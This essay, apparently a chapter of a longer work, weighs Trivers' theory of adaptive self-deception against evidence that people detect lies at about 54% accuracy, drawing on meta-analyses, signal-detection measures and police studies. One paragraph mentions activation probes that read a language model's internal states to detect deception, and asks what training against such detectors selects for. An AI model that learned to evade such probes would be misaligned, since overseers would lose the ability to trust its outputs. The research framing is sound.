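# Weak human lie detection and the case against adaptive self-deception

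## Trivers' argument for self-deception and the objection from weak lie detection

Self-deception is common in humans but hard to explain by evolution. People hold flattering or comforting beliefs that the evidence does not support, and they often avoid the evidence altogether. Scientific American's *The Hidden Logic of Deception* gives everyday examples, such as people thinking themselves more moral than average, or less likely to fall ill or have an accident. Natural selection has not removed the habit, though one would expect it to, since an animal that misjudges its own condition should be worse off.

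The best-known explanation of self-deception comes from Robert Trivers (1943–2026), an American evolutionary biologist whose papers of the early 1970s on altruism, parental investment and family conflict helped to found sociobiology. He proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, since a speaker who believes a falsehood shows none of the signs that might betray a liar. Trivers first described the idea in 1976, according to Skeptic's *Robert L. Trivers, Evolutionary Biologist Who Transformed the Science of Social Behavior* (2026). He and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the theory in full in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011).

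The proposal works only if listeners can read those signs. In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Critics have concluded that the theory assumes a risk of detection that hardly exists. Whether they are right depends on much more than that number, starting with what counts as lying and deceiving.

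### Lying, deceiving and being sincere

Suppose the owner of a house with a leaking roof wants to sell the house. If the owner has seen the rotten beams in the loft but tells a buyer that the roof is sound, the owner is lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that another person will believe it.

In another version, the owner noticed a brown stain on the bedroom ceiling two winters ago. She decided it was old, found reasons never to climb into the loft, and no longer thinks about it. When the buyer asks, she also answers that the roof is sound. She is sincere, which means only that she believes what she says. She is also a self-deceiver, because she holds a false belief that suits her and holds it through a motivated bias in seeking, reading or remembering information. An owner who had searched the loft properly with a torch and missed a leak behind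 the insulation would be just as wrong about the roof, but he would be an honest speaker, because he would be sincere and his belief would not come from a motivated bias.

The buyer can protect himself in two ways. He can question the owner and watch for signs that she does not believe her own answer (a sincerity check), or he can send a surveyor up the ladder to test whether her statement is true (a fact check). A liar risks failing both. A self-deceiver passes the sincerity check, but the surveyor's report ruins her sale just as it would a liar's. Self-deception therefore protects only against sincerity checks, and selection would not favour it if buyers relied wholly on surveyors.

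In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, a reply to von Hippel and Trivers, the psychologist Aldert Vrij (2011) points out that people who believe their own stories are not lying. Given the definition of a lie above, he is right, so self-deception cannot make anyone a better liar. The theory survives if deception is wider than lying. Biologists already need a wider sense, because a harmless hoverfly with the stripes of a wasp deceives birds without intending anything. Deception in this sense is behaviour or appearance whose function is to produce a false belief, or something like one, in another creature. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* defends an account of this sort for human beings, using function where older accounts used intention. On that account, the self-deceiving owner's sincere assurance deceives the buyer if people have the habit of not looking *because*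 it led their ancestors to mislead others at a profit. This historical claim is the one in dispute. From here on, "adaptive self-deception" means that natural selection favoured self-deception because it helps people deceive others.

Older accounts made intention central to self-deception too. But an owner who sets out to fool herself has to know of the plan to carry it out, and has to be ignorant of it to fall for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* calls this the dynamic or strategic paradox. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, raises the same complaint against the traditional view and divides its rivals into those on which self-deceivers act intentionally without intending to deceive themselves, and those that drop intention entirely. A definition by motivated bias belongs with the rivals, because it requires only that the owner want the roof to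 be sound and let that wish influence where she looks.

Steven Pinker (2011), who broadly supports Trivers, sets a stricter standard in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*. He reserves the term "self-deception" for a mind that holds two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one systematically wrong, where the part with the accurate version controls what information reaches the other part. A thermostat that reads two degrees high is inaccurate, not self-deceived. By this standard, the owner with the stained ceiling qualifies only if some part of her mind has registered the leak and keeps it from the rest. Von Hippel and Trivers think that minds can be divided in this way, and they point to known splits between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. However, much of the experimental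 evidence does not show that people hold both representations. Pinker discusses one well-known experiment on people's inflated images of their own faces and asks whether anything shows that a more accurate image exists elsewhere in the brain. The broader definition, which requires only motivated bias, is easier to meet. It fits the owner who never climbed the ladder, since she may have no hidden knowledge of the beams, only a suspicion that she chose not to follow up.

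### The 1976 passage and the arms race

Trivers first made the argument in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins' book *The Selfish Gene*. If deceit is fundamental to animal communication, he wrote, then "there must be strong selection to spot deception", and this should select for some self-deception, making certain facts and motives unconscious so that "the subtle signs of self-knowledge" do not reveal the deception. Pinker calls the sentence an offhand comment and suggests that it may have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences.

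The sentence summarizes an arms race between speakers and listeners. Their interests conflict, since the owner gains if the buyer believes her about the roof, and the buyer loses. If such encounters recur over many generations, listeners who can detect lies lose less, and the heritable abilities that help them do so will spread. Liars whose voices shake then do worse than those whose voices are steady, so selection begins to favour speakers who do not show signs of lying.

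A speaker can avoid showing signs of deception in two ways. She can get better at concealment, controlling her face and voice while still knowing about the leak, or she can lose the knowledge. If she believes the roof is sound, she has nothing to conceal and needs no skill in acting. Trivers claims that selection favored the second way at least some of the time. The 1976 sentence does not show why, since better acting would also have met the need. The 2011 article gives part of the answer by arguing that the effort of concealment itself produces signs.

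The second route has a drawback, which Pinker's commentary explains well. Suppose someone dresses too warmly every day. It would be more sensible to change their rule for when to put on a sweater than to rig the thermometer, because other decisions also depend on the thermometer. If it reads 35°F when the true temperature is 30°F, they will leave their potted plants outside and the plants will freeze. More generally, when several decisions depend on the same information, it is better to adjust the decision that is going wrong than to falsify the information for all of them.

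The same reasoning applies to the house. The lying owner changes only what she tells buyers. She can still put a bucket under the leak, set money aside for the beams, accept a low offer quickly and avoid the buyer whose brother is a roofer. The self-deceiver makes all these decisions with the false belief in mind, so she turns down the low offer, stores her furniture in the loft and is surprised by what the survey finds. If nobody could tell a liar from an honest speaker, lying would be the better strategy, and self-deception would be a handicap with no benefit. Conscious lying must therefore carry some penalty before self-deception can be an advantage. In Trivers' theory that penalty is detection by listeners, which is why Pinker holds that self-deception is adaptive only where an audience can detect deception.

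### Four kinds of cue

A cue is an observable sign, such as a higher voice or a pause, that occurs more often when people lie than when they tell the truth. Von Hippel and Trivers trace cues to four sources: nervousness, suppression, mental load and personal habit.

The lying owner fears being caught because she knows what she stands to lose, and the nervousness this causes can show in her voice or hands. The self-deceiver doesn't have this fear because she believes what she is saying. But she may still be nervous about the sale, as an honest owner may be, so nervousness helps the buyer detect a lie only to the extent that liars show more of it than worried people telling the truth.

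Suppression is the attempt to hide nervousness. A liar who fears that fidgeting will expose her holds her hands still, which can look unnatural, and her effort to keep her voice level makes it sound tense. Of the sources of cues to lying, suppression supports Trivers' argument most, because it bears on whether a speaker does better to pretend to believe a falsehood or to actually believe it. If suppression leaves its own signs, a liar cannot remove every sign by trying harder, and a speaker who believes what she says has an advantage because she has nothing to suppress. The size of that advantage depends on how visible the signs are and whether practice removes them.

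Mental load is the effort of lying. The owner has to avoid mentioning the rotten beams, invent a history for the roof, remember what she told the agent last week and watch how the buyer is reacting. Trivers gave mental load the most weight in his later accounts. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* reports his view that people who are lying have to think too hard, and that as a result they blink and fidget less, gesture less with their hands, pause for longer and speak at a higher pitch. Some of these effects look like products of suppression or nervousness, so an observer who notices a higher pitch cannot tell which process caused it. Trivers also made an exception for well-rehearsed lies, which is awkward for the theory because rehearsal lightens the load without changing what the liar believes. An owner who has told the same story to ten buyers may tell it as easily as the truth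 while still knowing that the roof leaks.

The last source is personal habit. One person laughs before a lie, and another becomes oddly formal. Such a habit helps only listeners who know the speaker well enough to have learned it, who might include a sister or a business partner but not a stranger buying a house. Believing the lie would remove these signs too, provided that the speaker's knowledge that she is lying triggers the habit. If this source mattered much in human evolution, the listeners who drove the arms race were relatives, mates and neighbours, who met the same speakers again and again.

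All four sources arise from the speaker's awareness that the statement is false. The theory is appealing because a speaker who came to believe the statement would eliminate all four at once. But the list doesn't establish that listeners ever made much use of the signs. Liars may show signs from all four sources, and listeners may still miss nearly all of them or see them in honest people so often that they don't help detect lies.

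Von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged that their hypothesis depends mainly on people being good at detecting deception. They maintained that people are good at it and set aside the laboratory results, arguing that experiments differ from ordinary life in ways that make liars harder to catch. Critics attacked this assumption, but Trivers kept the theory and returned to it eleven years later in *The better to fool you with* (Butterworth, Trivers and von Hippel, 2022).

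### The objection

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that carried the 2011 article, prints replies from other researchers beside its main articles, and several of the replies went straight for the assumption about detection. Vrij, who studies lie detection for a living, wrote that von Hippel and Trivers call people quite good lie detectors without offering evidence for it, that the available literature contradicts them, and that their reasons for discounting that literature are unconvincing. The psychologist David Dunning and the philosopher Ellen Fridland also objected that listeners who are poor at catching lies give speakers little need to believe their own. Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

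1. People who have only a speaker's behaviour to go on tell lies from truths at a rate near chance.
2. So conscious liars face little selective pressure from listeners who read their behaviour.
3. So a speaker who comes to believe a falsehood gains little over a speaker who simply tells it as a lie.
4. No other benefit of self-deception fills the gap.

If all four assumptions hold, the gains from self-deception are smaller than the harm from acting on false beliefs, and natural selection is unlikely to have favoured self-deception as a means of deceiving others. This argument also assumes that acting on false beliefs is harmful. Pinker and Trivers share that assumption with the critics, and without it Trivers would have had no puzzle to solve.

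Premise 1 can be tested by measurement, but it must be restricted to detecting lies from behaviour. People often discover lies from documents or third parties, as the buyer does from his surveyor. Such discoveries don't support Trivers, because these sources expose false claims whether or not the speaker believes them. *How accurately people judge lies* covers the experiments behind the premise. *Whether laboratory studies understate detection in real life* covers von Hippel and Trivers' defence, along with the possibility that friends and relatives detect lies better than strangers in a laboratory.

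The inference to premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because it uses how well people detect lies now to judge how much pressure liars faced during human evolution. Present weakness could have more than one history. Listeners may never have been good at detecting lies, or they may have been good at it until speakers became better at deceiving them. *Why people might be poor at spotting lies, and what each explanation implies* tests the premise by examining which of these histories would leave Trivers' argument intact.

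Whether premise 3 holds depends on the size of the effects. Detection slightly better than chance still raises a liar's risk of being caught, and even a small rise could matter a great deal if liars are exiled or beaten. It could matter very little if the false belief does the believer a lot of harm. Verbal argument cannot settle how these quantities trade off, and *How strong detection must be before sincerity pays* works out the threshold. Premises 1 to 3 also assume a human listener who relies on sight and hearing. An activation probe is instead a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal numerical states and estimates whether its output is deceptive, and training can shape a model somewhat as selection shapes a species. *Lie detectors for AI systems and how well they work* examines whether premise 1 holds for such tools, and *What training with a lie detector selects for*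 examines premises 2 and 3.

Pinker gives the best support for premise 4, although he offered the argument in the theory's defence. Psychologists often say that people are over-optimistic because optimism motivates them, and Pinker asks why anyone would design a mind that way. A venture with a 35% chance of success can be a good bet, but a person who acts only when the odds seem better than 50% will turn it down. Deluding this person into thinking the chance is 70% would make them act, but so would lowering their threshold to 30% and leaving the estimate accurate. The second design avoids a false estimate that could spoil other decisions. An adaptive explanation of optimism would have to show why the first design is better, and Pinker doubts that anyone can.

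The thermometer argument is strong against wholly internal benefits, where the person fools nobody except himself. It does not cover every benefit that self-deception could have without a lie detector, because an audience can matter for reasons other than catching lies. Voters and suitors may respond to confidence without asking whether it is sincere. A buyer who discovers the leak may be more forgiving towards an owner who really did not know, and von Hippel and Trivers count milder punishment and a lighter mental load among the advantages of self-deception. In these cases Pinker's remedy, an accurate belief and a different decision rule, has to compete with sincere false belief in its effect on other people. It may do well enough, as confidence tricksters show, but the argument no longer guarantees it. *Benefits of self-deception that need no lie detector* tests whether such gains are large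 enough to defeat premise 4, and *What the evidence supports* gives the verdict on all four.

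## How accurately people judge lies

The finding that people distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance comes from an experiment that psychologists have run, with variations, since the 1940s. Researchers record people making true and false statements, for example about their opinions or an event they witnessed. Strangers then watch the recordings and decide on the spot whether each statement is a lie, without being able to check anything. Usually half of the statements are lies, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

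Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 published and unpublished reports of such experiments, covering 4,435 speakers and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, each from a different speaker and 52 seconds long. The analysis excluded speakers and judges younger than 17, as well as experiments in which the judges already knew the speakers, had special training or could use an aid such as a polygraph. Children do not seem to be much easier to read, however. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, which summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis by Jennifer Gongola and colleagues, reports that adults generally do no better than chance at detecting children's lies.

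The 292 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection sorted statements into lies and truths with an average accuracy of 54%, or 53.5% when more precise results count for more. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one in seven groups passed 60%. Much of the spread came from small samples. Results varied widely among studies with few judgments but lay close to the mean in those with thousands, as one would expect if nearly all of them measured the same modest ability. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. An experiment in which strangers' true accuracy was 65% would therefore be very unusual.

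### Truth bias and d-prime

The 54% is an average of judges' accuracy on truths, which was 61%, and on lies, which was 47%. The difference comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than false. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, measures it as the share of all messages that judges call honest. In these experiments that share is about 57%, because judges believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are more trusting in daily life, because experiments force judges to consider whether each statement is a lie, and people seldom do that in conversation.

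Truth bias makes the percentage of lies caught a poor measure of skill. A judge who called every statement a lie would catch all the lies without being able to tell them from truths. Signal detection theory, a statistical method, separates skill from bias. It assumes that each statement gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, and that the strength of these impressions follows one bell curve for truths and another, slightly higher on the scale, for lies. The judge picks a cutoff and calls everything above it a lie. D-prime measures skill as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Suspicious judges use a lower cutoff than trusting ones, but this doesn't affect d-prime.

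The calculation needs only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is 0.47. The false-alarm rate is 0.39, because judges wrongly called 39% of the truths lies. The function z turns each rate into a position on the bell curve:

d-prime = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

Bond and DePaulo calculated d-prime separately for 207 groups of judges and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. At a d-prime of 0.20, the curves for lies and truths overlap almost completely, and a randomly chosen lie will seem more dishonest to a judge than a randomly chosen truth about 56% of the time.

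More suspicion would not make people more accurate. If a warning made judges warier, so that they caught 60% of the lies instead of 47%, but their d-prime stayed at 0.20, they would also mistake 52% of the truths for lies. Their overall accuracy would still be 54%. Consistent with this, groups that caught more of the lies tended to recognize fewer of the truths (correlation −0.53), and how often a group called statements true was unrelated to its accuracy.

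### What an accusation is worth

In most settings, far fewer than half of the statements people hear are lies. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie, and a listener of average ability hears 1,000 statements. She correctly identifies 47 of the 100 lies but also mistakes 351 of the 900 true statements for lies. When she judges a statement to be a lie, the chance that it is one is just under 12%, barely above the 10% base rate. When she judges a statement true, the chance that it is a lie falls to about 9%. She would have made fewer mistakes by believing everyone, because she would have been right 900 times instead of 596.

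The same holds at other base rates. A "lie" verdict multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If half of the statements are lies, the verdict raises the probability from 50% to about 55%.

The case for adaptive self-deception depends on how much more often people accuse liars than honest speakers. In experiments, judges thought liars were lying 47% of the time and truthful speakers were lying 39% of the time. If a self-deceiver comes across exactly like an honest speaker, believing her own falsehood lowers her chance of being accused by a single stranger by eight percentage points. The gain can't be larger because judges doubt honest people nearly as often as they doubt liars. If house buyers judged this way, almost two in five would still suspect an owner who had persuaded herself that her roof was sound.

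The low base rate may shrink the gain further. A listener whose accusations are wrong 88% of the time has good reason not to act on them, and a liar whom nobody punishes loses nothing by arousing suspicion. But a listener with plenty of other sellers to choose from loses little by refusing a deal on a weak suspicion. The eight-point difference could then mean eight lost sales in every hundred. *How strong detection must be before sincerity pays* shows when a difference of this size is enough.

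### Why Bond and DePaulo call the ability nontrivial

Bond and DePaulo call people's ability to detect lies "nontrivial" and report an effect size, d, of about 0.40. This figure can't be compared directly with the d-prime of 0.20, because d and d-prime measure different things.

The statistic d is the share of truths that judges believed minus the share of lies they believed, divided by the standard deviation across judges. It therefore compares the average judge's success with how much judges' scores differ. D-prime compares how much more honest truths seem than lies with how much individual statements vary in how honest they seem.

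A rough calculation shows where the larger number comes from. Judges believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, a difference of eight points. In the typical study a judge sees eight truths and eight lies. With so few statements, luck alone gives the scores of equally able judges a standard deviation of about 17 points. Eight divided by 17 is a little under 0.5, close to the published value. If each judge had seen 32 truths and 32 lies, the standard deviation from luck would have been only about nine points, and d would have been about 0.9, even though the judges were no better at spotting lies. In real experiments judges also differ in how trusting they are, so d would not rise quite that far, but it would still depend on the length of the test as well as on skill.

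Bond and DePaulo still had a good reason to use d: it can combine studies that ask for a yes-or-no verdict with studies that ask for a rating of honesty on a scale. Earlier reviews of rating studies had found d values between 0.86 and 1.14, which suggested that people were very good at detecting lies, while reviews of yes-or-no studies put accuracy at about 57%. In Bond and DePaulo's much larger collection, the average d for ratings fell to about 0.35, and the conflict largely disappeared.

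They called this ability "nontrivial" because a d of 0.40 is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. That supports the claim that people have some real ability, and the 54% accuracy rate is far too consistent to be luck. But that ranking does not measure how likely a liar is to be caught, so the eight-point difference matters more than d for Trivers' theory.

### Whether some people are better at it

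A few people could be excellent at spotting lies even if the average accuracy is 54%. This would matter in a small community, where one such person could warn everybody else.

Bond and DePaulo looked for these people in a second meta-analysis in 2008, which covered 142 studies and 19,801 judges. Bower writes in *Lie defectives*, a news report on the work, that the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than the best scores expected if that many people had guessed. On a short test, some people will score high by luck. If people judged 16 statements by flipping a coin, about one in 26 would get at least 12 (75%) right. After Bond and DePaulo corrected for this kind of error, individual abilities clustered close to 54%.

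Differences among speakers were larger. Some people seem honest whatever they say, and others seem shifty even when telling the truth. Judges believed liars with a credible manner more often than they believed truthful people without one. If an honest-looking manner is partly heritable, selection could favour it directly, with no need for self-deception.

Professionals whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, are no better at detecting them than other people. Bond and DePaulo (2006) found 20 comparisons in which such professionals and other people judged the same statements. The difference in accuracy was close to zero and slightly favoured the nonprofessionals. Aamodt and Custer (2006) reached the same result in a meta-analysis of 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Accuracy was not significantly related to participants' age, education,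 experience, gender or confidence in their judgments.

The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan disputes this. She and Paul Ekman had reported that a minority of police officers and psychotherapists are very accurate with the kinds of lies they meet at work. O'Sullivan told Bower that differences between people do appear "if you pick your subjects appropriately". Pooling many occupations and many kinds of lies could hide such a narrow skill. But choosing people for their high scores also selects some who were lucky, so testing her claim requires checking whether the same people score well again on new statements. The section *Whether laboratory studies understate detection in real life* covers her other evidence, which concerned high-stakes lies by real suspects.

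### Words, voice and face

Accuracy depends a little on what the judges can see and hear. Bond and DePaulo's averages for the main formats were:

| What judges had to go on | Judged correctly | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound without video | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

People who judge lies from silent video barely do better than guessing, whether they see only the face, only the body or both. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen had predicted that the body would reveal lies more than the face, since people control their faces more carefully. The few studies that showed judges only a speaker's body did not support this prediction.

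In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript judged lies better than those who watched silent video, and about as well as those who could hear the speaker. A 2026 experiment with 246 participants, *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, likewise found no significant difference between audio, transcripts and video with sound.

Judges get almost nothing from what they see, which counts against Trivers's argument because several of the signs on his list, such as blinking less and gesturing less, are visible. The overall accuracy figure of 54% does not show this. A tense or high-pitched voice should give listeners an advantage over readers, but the experiments do not show a reliable one. Judges seem to get most of the information they use from the words.

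Believing a falsehood does not necessarily improve what a speaker says about it. An owner who has never climbed into her loft cannot describe the beams, even if she believes they are sound. If buyers doubt her because her account is thin, they will doubt her just as much when she is sincere. Sincere belief would remove the verbal signs that come from the mental load of lying, such as contradictions, but any part of the eight-point gap that comes from thin or implausible stories may remain. Eight points is therefore better treated as the most that sincerity could gain in these experiments than as the likely gain.

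Practice may help liars as well. In experiments that varied whether speakers had time to prepare, judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when the speakers had prepared (d = 0.14). Comparisons between studies give mixed results, but the experimental finding agrees with the exception Trivers made for well-rehearsed lies.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Judges could do badly because they look for the wrong signs. They could also do badly because liars give off few signs to find.

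People believe in the wrong signs of lying. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact, but liars don't do this more than truthful people do. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) pooled the evidence on 158 cues from 120 studies and found that nearly three quarters had no link with lying, including gaze aversion, fidgeting, blushing and speech disturbances. Liars did have more dilated pupils and higher voices, and they spoke more briefly and gave fewer details. Their stories were also somewhat less plausible and less logically organized.

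Even these differences are small. Liars came across as more nervous than truthful speakers, with an effect size of 0.27. If a judge used that difference perfectly and had nothing else to go on, he would be right about 55% of the time. The link between lying and giving few details is stronger, with a correlation of 0.20, and perfect use of it would bring him to about 58%. (Both figures assume that half of the statements are lies and that the cue follows bell curves of equal width.)

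Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They used the lens model, the psychologist Egon Brunswik's method for studying judgments based on uncertain signs. For each behaviour, they collected its correlations with actual lying and with judges' verdicts that someone is lying. For the number of details in a statement, these are −0.20 and −0.37. Judges correctly treat detailed statements as more likely to be true.

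The model then combines the behaviours. One equation predicts from them who is lying, and another predicts whom the judges will accuse. Leaving aside a small remainder for information that the measured behaviours do not capture, accuracy is the product of three quantities:

accuracy ≈ (how well behaviour predicts lying) × (how well behaviour predicts verdicts) × (how closely the two predictions match)

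Suppose, hypothetically, that behaviour predicts lying with a correlation of 0.3 and predicts verdicts with a correlation of 0.7, and that the match is perfect, meaning judges look for exactly the right signs. They would still do badly, with an accuracy of 0.21, which happens to equal Bond and DePaulo's average expressed as a correlation. Even if they applied their rule with perfect consistency, their accuracy could not exceed 0.3, because the behaviour contains no more information than that.

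In Hartwig and Bond's data, the behaviours that went with lying were mostly the same ones that led judges to suspect it, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 between the two sets in separate analyses. Eye contact was only weakly related to the verdicts (−0.15), despite what people say in surveys. Judges reacted much more to speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Hartwig and Bond concluded that people's intuitions are better than their stated beliefs, and that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak. If they are right, teaching people the correct cues should not help much. The results of *I Told You So!* fit that prediction. Participants with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were somewhat better at recognizing true statements, but no better at recognizing lies.

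Weak cues matter for the evolutionary argument because they mean that ordinary people can already lie knowingly with few visible signs. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that suppressing nervousness leaves its own traces, but if so, those traces are too faint or too irregular for strangers to use in these experiments. A defender of adaptive self-deception can reply, without disputing the measurements, that most experimental lies are trivial and the speakers have little to suppress.

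The published effects may even be too large. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) simulated how research on cues accumulates and argued that publication bias, small samples and the small number of estimates for many cues could greatly inflate the reported effects. If researchers compare 20 liars with 20 truthful speakers, a difference in a cue will be statistically significant by the usual standard only if it is at least 0.64 standard deviations in that sample. If journals print only significant results, every published estimate will be 0.64 or more, even if the real difference is 0.1 or zero. A cue that only two or three such studies have examined can therefore look strong by chance.

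Publication bias does not seem to have inflated the 54% average accuracy. Unpublished studies in Bond and DePaulo's collection averaged 53.8% accuracy, and published studies averaged 53.2%. Many researchers who measured accuracy were also comparing conditions, so they could publish an interesting comparison even when overall accuracy was unimpressive.

Individual speakers may show stronger signs of lying than the weak averages suggest. *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* (2024) points out that some studies found liars moving their legs more, while others found them moving their legs less. Nervousness and the effort to hide it can have opposite effects. If half of all liars become restless and the other half become stiff, the average difference can be zero even though every liar's behaviour has changed. A stranger doesn't know how the speaker normally sits and so cannot recognise such a change,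 but a friend or relative perhaps could.

### Whether newer work changes the figure

Bond and DePaulo's collection ends in 2005, but later work has given little reason to revise the 54%. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data, focusing on truth bias and on the equal numbers of lies and truths used in nearly all the experiments. These issues affect how well the 54% applies to ordinary life more than they affect the measure of how well people separate lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo had made a similar point, estimating that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lies and about 48% where almost everybody does.

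Individual recent experiments have found accuracy at or below the old average. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, people believed 56% of true videos and 52% of false ones, a d-prime of about 0.1. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), people judging without help were right 46% of the time, not significantly different from chance. They called 19% of the statements lies, and most of those accusations were wrong.

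The 2024 experiment complicates the idea that cues are simply scarce. A machine-learning classifier, trained on examples with known answers, judged the statements correctly 67% of the time. The statements therefore contained more information than people drew from them, so poor human performance does not prove that lies leave no trace. But this unused information would not have put much pressure on ancestral liars, since listeners could not catch them with cues they failed to use.

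People can do much better when they have evidence other than behaviour. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (2024) describes a game in which players could notice when an opponent's reports were improbable. They caught 36% of the lies and wrongly suspected a lie on 15% of the trials, and their average d-prime was 0.77, more than three times the usual value. Players who paid more attention to improbable reports did better. However, noticing an improbable report is closer to checking a fact than to judging sincerity, so self-deception would not have protected the players who were caught.

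## Whether laboratory studies understate detection in real life

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that the experiments favour the liar, though they do not dispute that judges in them do little better than chance. Most of the lies are trivial, so the speaker has little to be nervous about, and the judge cannot ask questions. Judge and speaker are also strangers who will never meet again. People in a small community would have lied to relatives and neighbours about things that mattered, and would have had to answer questions afterwards.

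If these complaints are right, the 54% average understates the risk that conscious liars will be caught. But the extra detection supports the theory only if it comes from judging whether speakers are sincere, not from checking their claims against the facts.

### Trivial lies

The strongest figure supporting von Hippel and Trivers is the 72% accuracy they cite for police officers judging real interrogations. It appears to come from a 2006 experiment by Vrij, Samantha Mann and two colleagues, which had a matching result. Vrij is one of the theory's sharpest critics. *Just how good are police officers at detecting liars?* (Barrett, 2006) describes the design. Experienced officers watched four sets of clips, each on a separate occasion, showing real suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. They recognized 73% of the lies and 70% of the truths, although on average they thought they had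 done no better than chance.

Officers in this experiment accused liars 73% of the time and truthful suspects 30% of the time. The difference is 43 percentage points, compared with eight in the pooled laboratory results, and d-prime is about 1.1 instead of 0.2. *Detecting true lies* (Mann, Vrij and Bull, 2004) reported a smaller difference in an earlier experiment with similar material, in which 99 officers judged 54 true and false statements by suspects. According to Palo Alto University's *Interview Style and Deception Detection*, they recognized 66.2% of the lies and 63.6% of the truths, which means their accusation rate was about 30 percentage points higher for liars than for truthful suspects.

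These effects are large, but the stakes may not have caused them. Vrij's *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* describes how his group chose clips for a related study of 16 suspects' behaviour in interviews about murder, rape, arson and other serious crimes. The researchers used only statements that reliable witnesses or forensic evidence had shown to be true or false. One suspect truthfully described in detail how he had helped to kill someone, and later falsely denied any involvement. If the officers in the accuracy experiments saw many pairs like this, they could have done well without any skill at reading the speaker, by believing admissions and doubting denials, since few people falsely admit to a killing.

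The officers' accounts of their methods also suggest that they learned more from what suspects said than from how they behaved. In the 2004 experiment, officers who mentioned cues in the suspect's story tended to be more accurate, and those who mentioned gaze aversion and fidgeting tended to be less accurate. Some of what they noticed may therefore have been implausible content, which would be no more plausible if the suspect sincerely believed it.

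The behaviour of the 16 suspects fits part of Trivers' account better. When lying, they paused more and blinked less, and the men moved their hands and arms less. They did not look away or fidget more. Vrij attributes the pattern mainly to mental load, because nervous people blink more and people who are thinking hard blink less. Trivers had listed pauses, blinking and stillness as signs of lying. So important lies do seem to produce some of the signs he described, at least in this small group, but officers who judge by the popular signs of nervousness are looking for different ones.

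Experiments can isolate the effect of stakes by giving some liars a stronger reason to succeed. Vrij cites a series of such experiments in which high-stakes lies were easier to detect, although he notes that the stakes were never really high. In one from 1983, judges caught motivated liars more easily when they could see them, but less easily when they had only the words. Bond and DePaulo's comparison between studies, which included statements by real suspects, found no effect of motivation on accuracy. Motivated speakers looked more dishonest whether or not they were lying.

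O'Sullivan, who had defended the existence of skilled lie catchers, disagreed. In 2009 she and her colleagues compared police groups from 23 studies and reported that those judging high-stakes lies were more accurate than those judging low-stakes ones. They called the near-chance figure a "mistaken conclusion". Wright Whelan and Wheatcroft (2017) also hold that police officers consistently detect high-stakes deception. But studies of real suspects differ from studies of students in the topics, the speakers and the way researchers choose the clips, so researchers cannot attribute the whole difference in accuracy to stakes.

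*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) avoided some of these problems by leaving human judges out. Hartwig and Bond collected 144 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured at least two cues and calculated how well the cues together predicted lying. The researchers had fitted their prediction equations to statements whose truth they already knew, which exaggerates the equations' success. After correcting for this, Hartwig and Bond estimated that such equations would classify about 68% of new statements correctly.

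The equations predicted lying about as well for highly motivated speakers, most of them covering up a crime, as for speakers with no special motive. Before correction, the correlations between predicted and actual lying were 0.55 and 0.54. If important lies gave off more signs, the first correlation should have been clearly higher. Lies told with strong emotion were not significantly easier to predict than others (0.55 against 0.51). Only 16 of the groups were highly motivated, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect of stakes, but it should have detected a large one. Hartwig and Bond suggest that pressure affects liars and truthful people alike, so its effects do little to help an observer tell them apart.

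Von Hippel and Trivers are therefore right that police officers detect real suspects' lies better than studies of students' lies would suggest. But the evidence doesn't show that fear, or the effort to hide it, gives the suspects away.

### No questioning

Some of the highest scores in the field come from experiments in which the judge could ask questions. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, argued that researchers had been testing the wrong skill by asking people to watch passively for signs. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes their test of active questioning, in which thirty-three students took a difficult quiz with cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The researcher then left the room, giving the students a chance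 to look at the answers, and four did.

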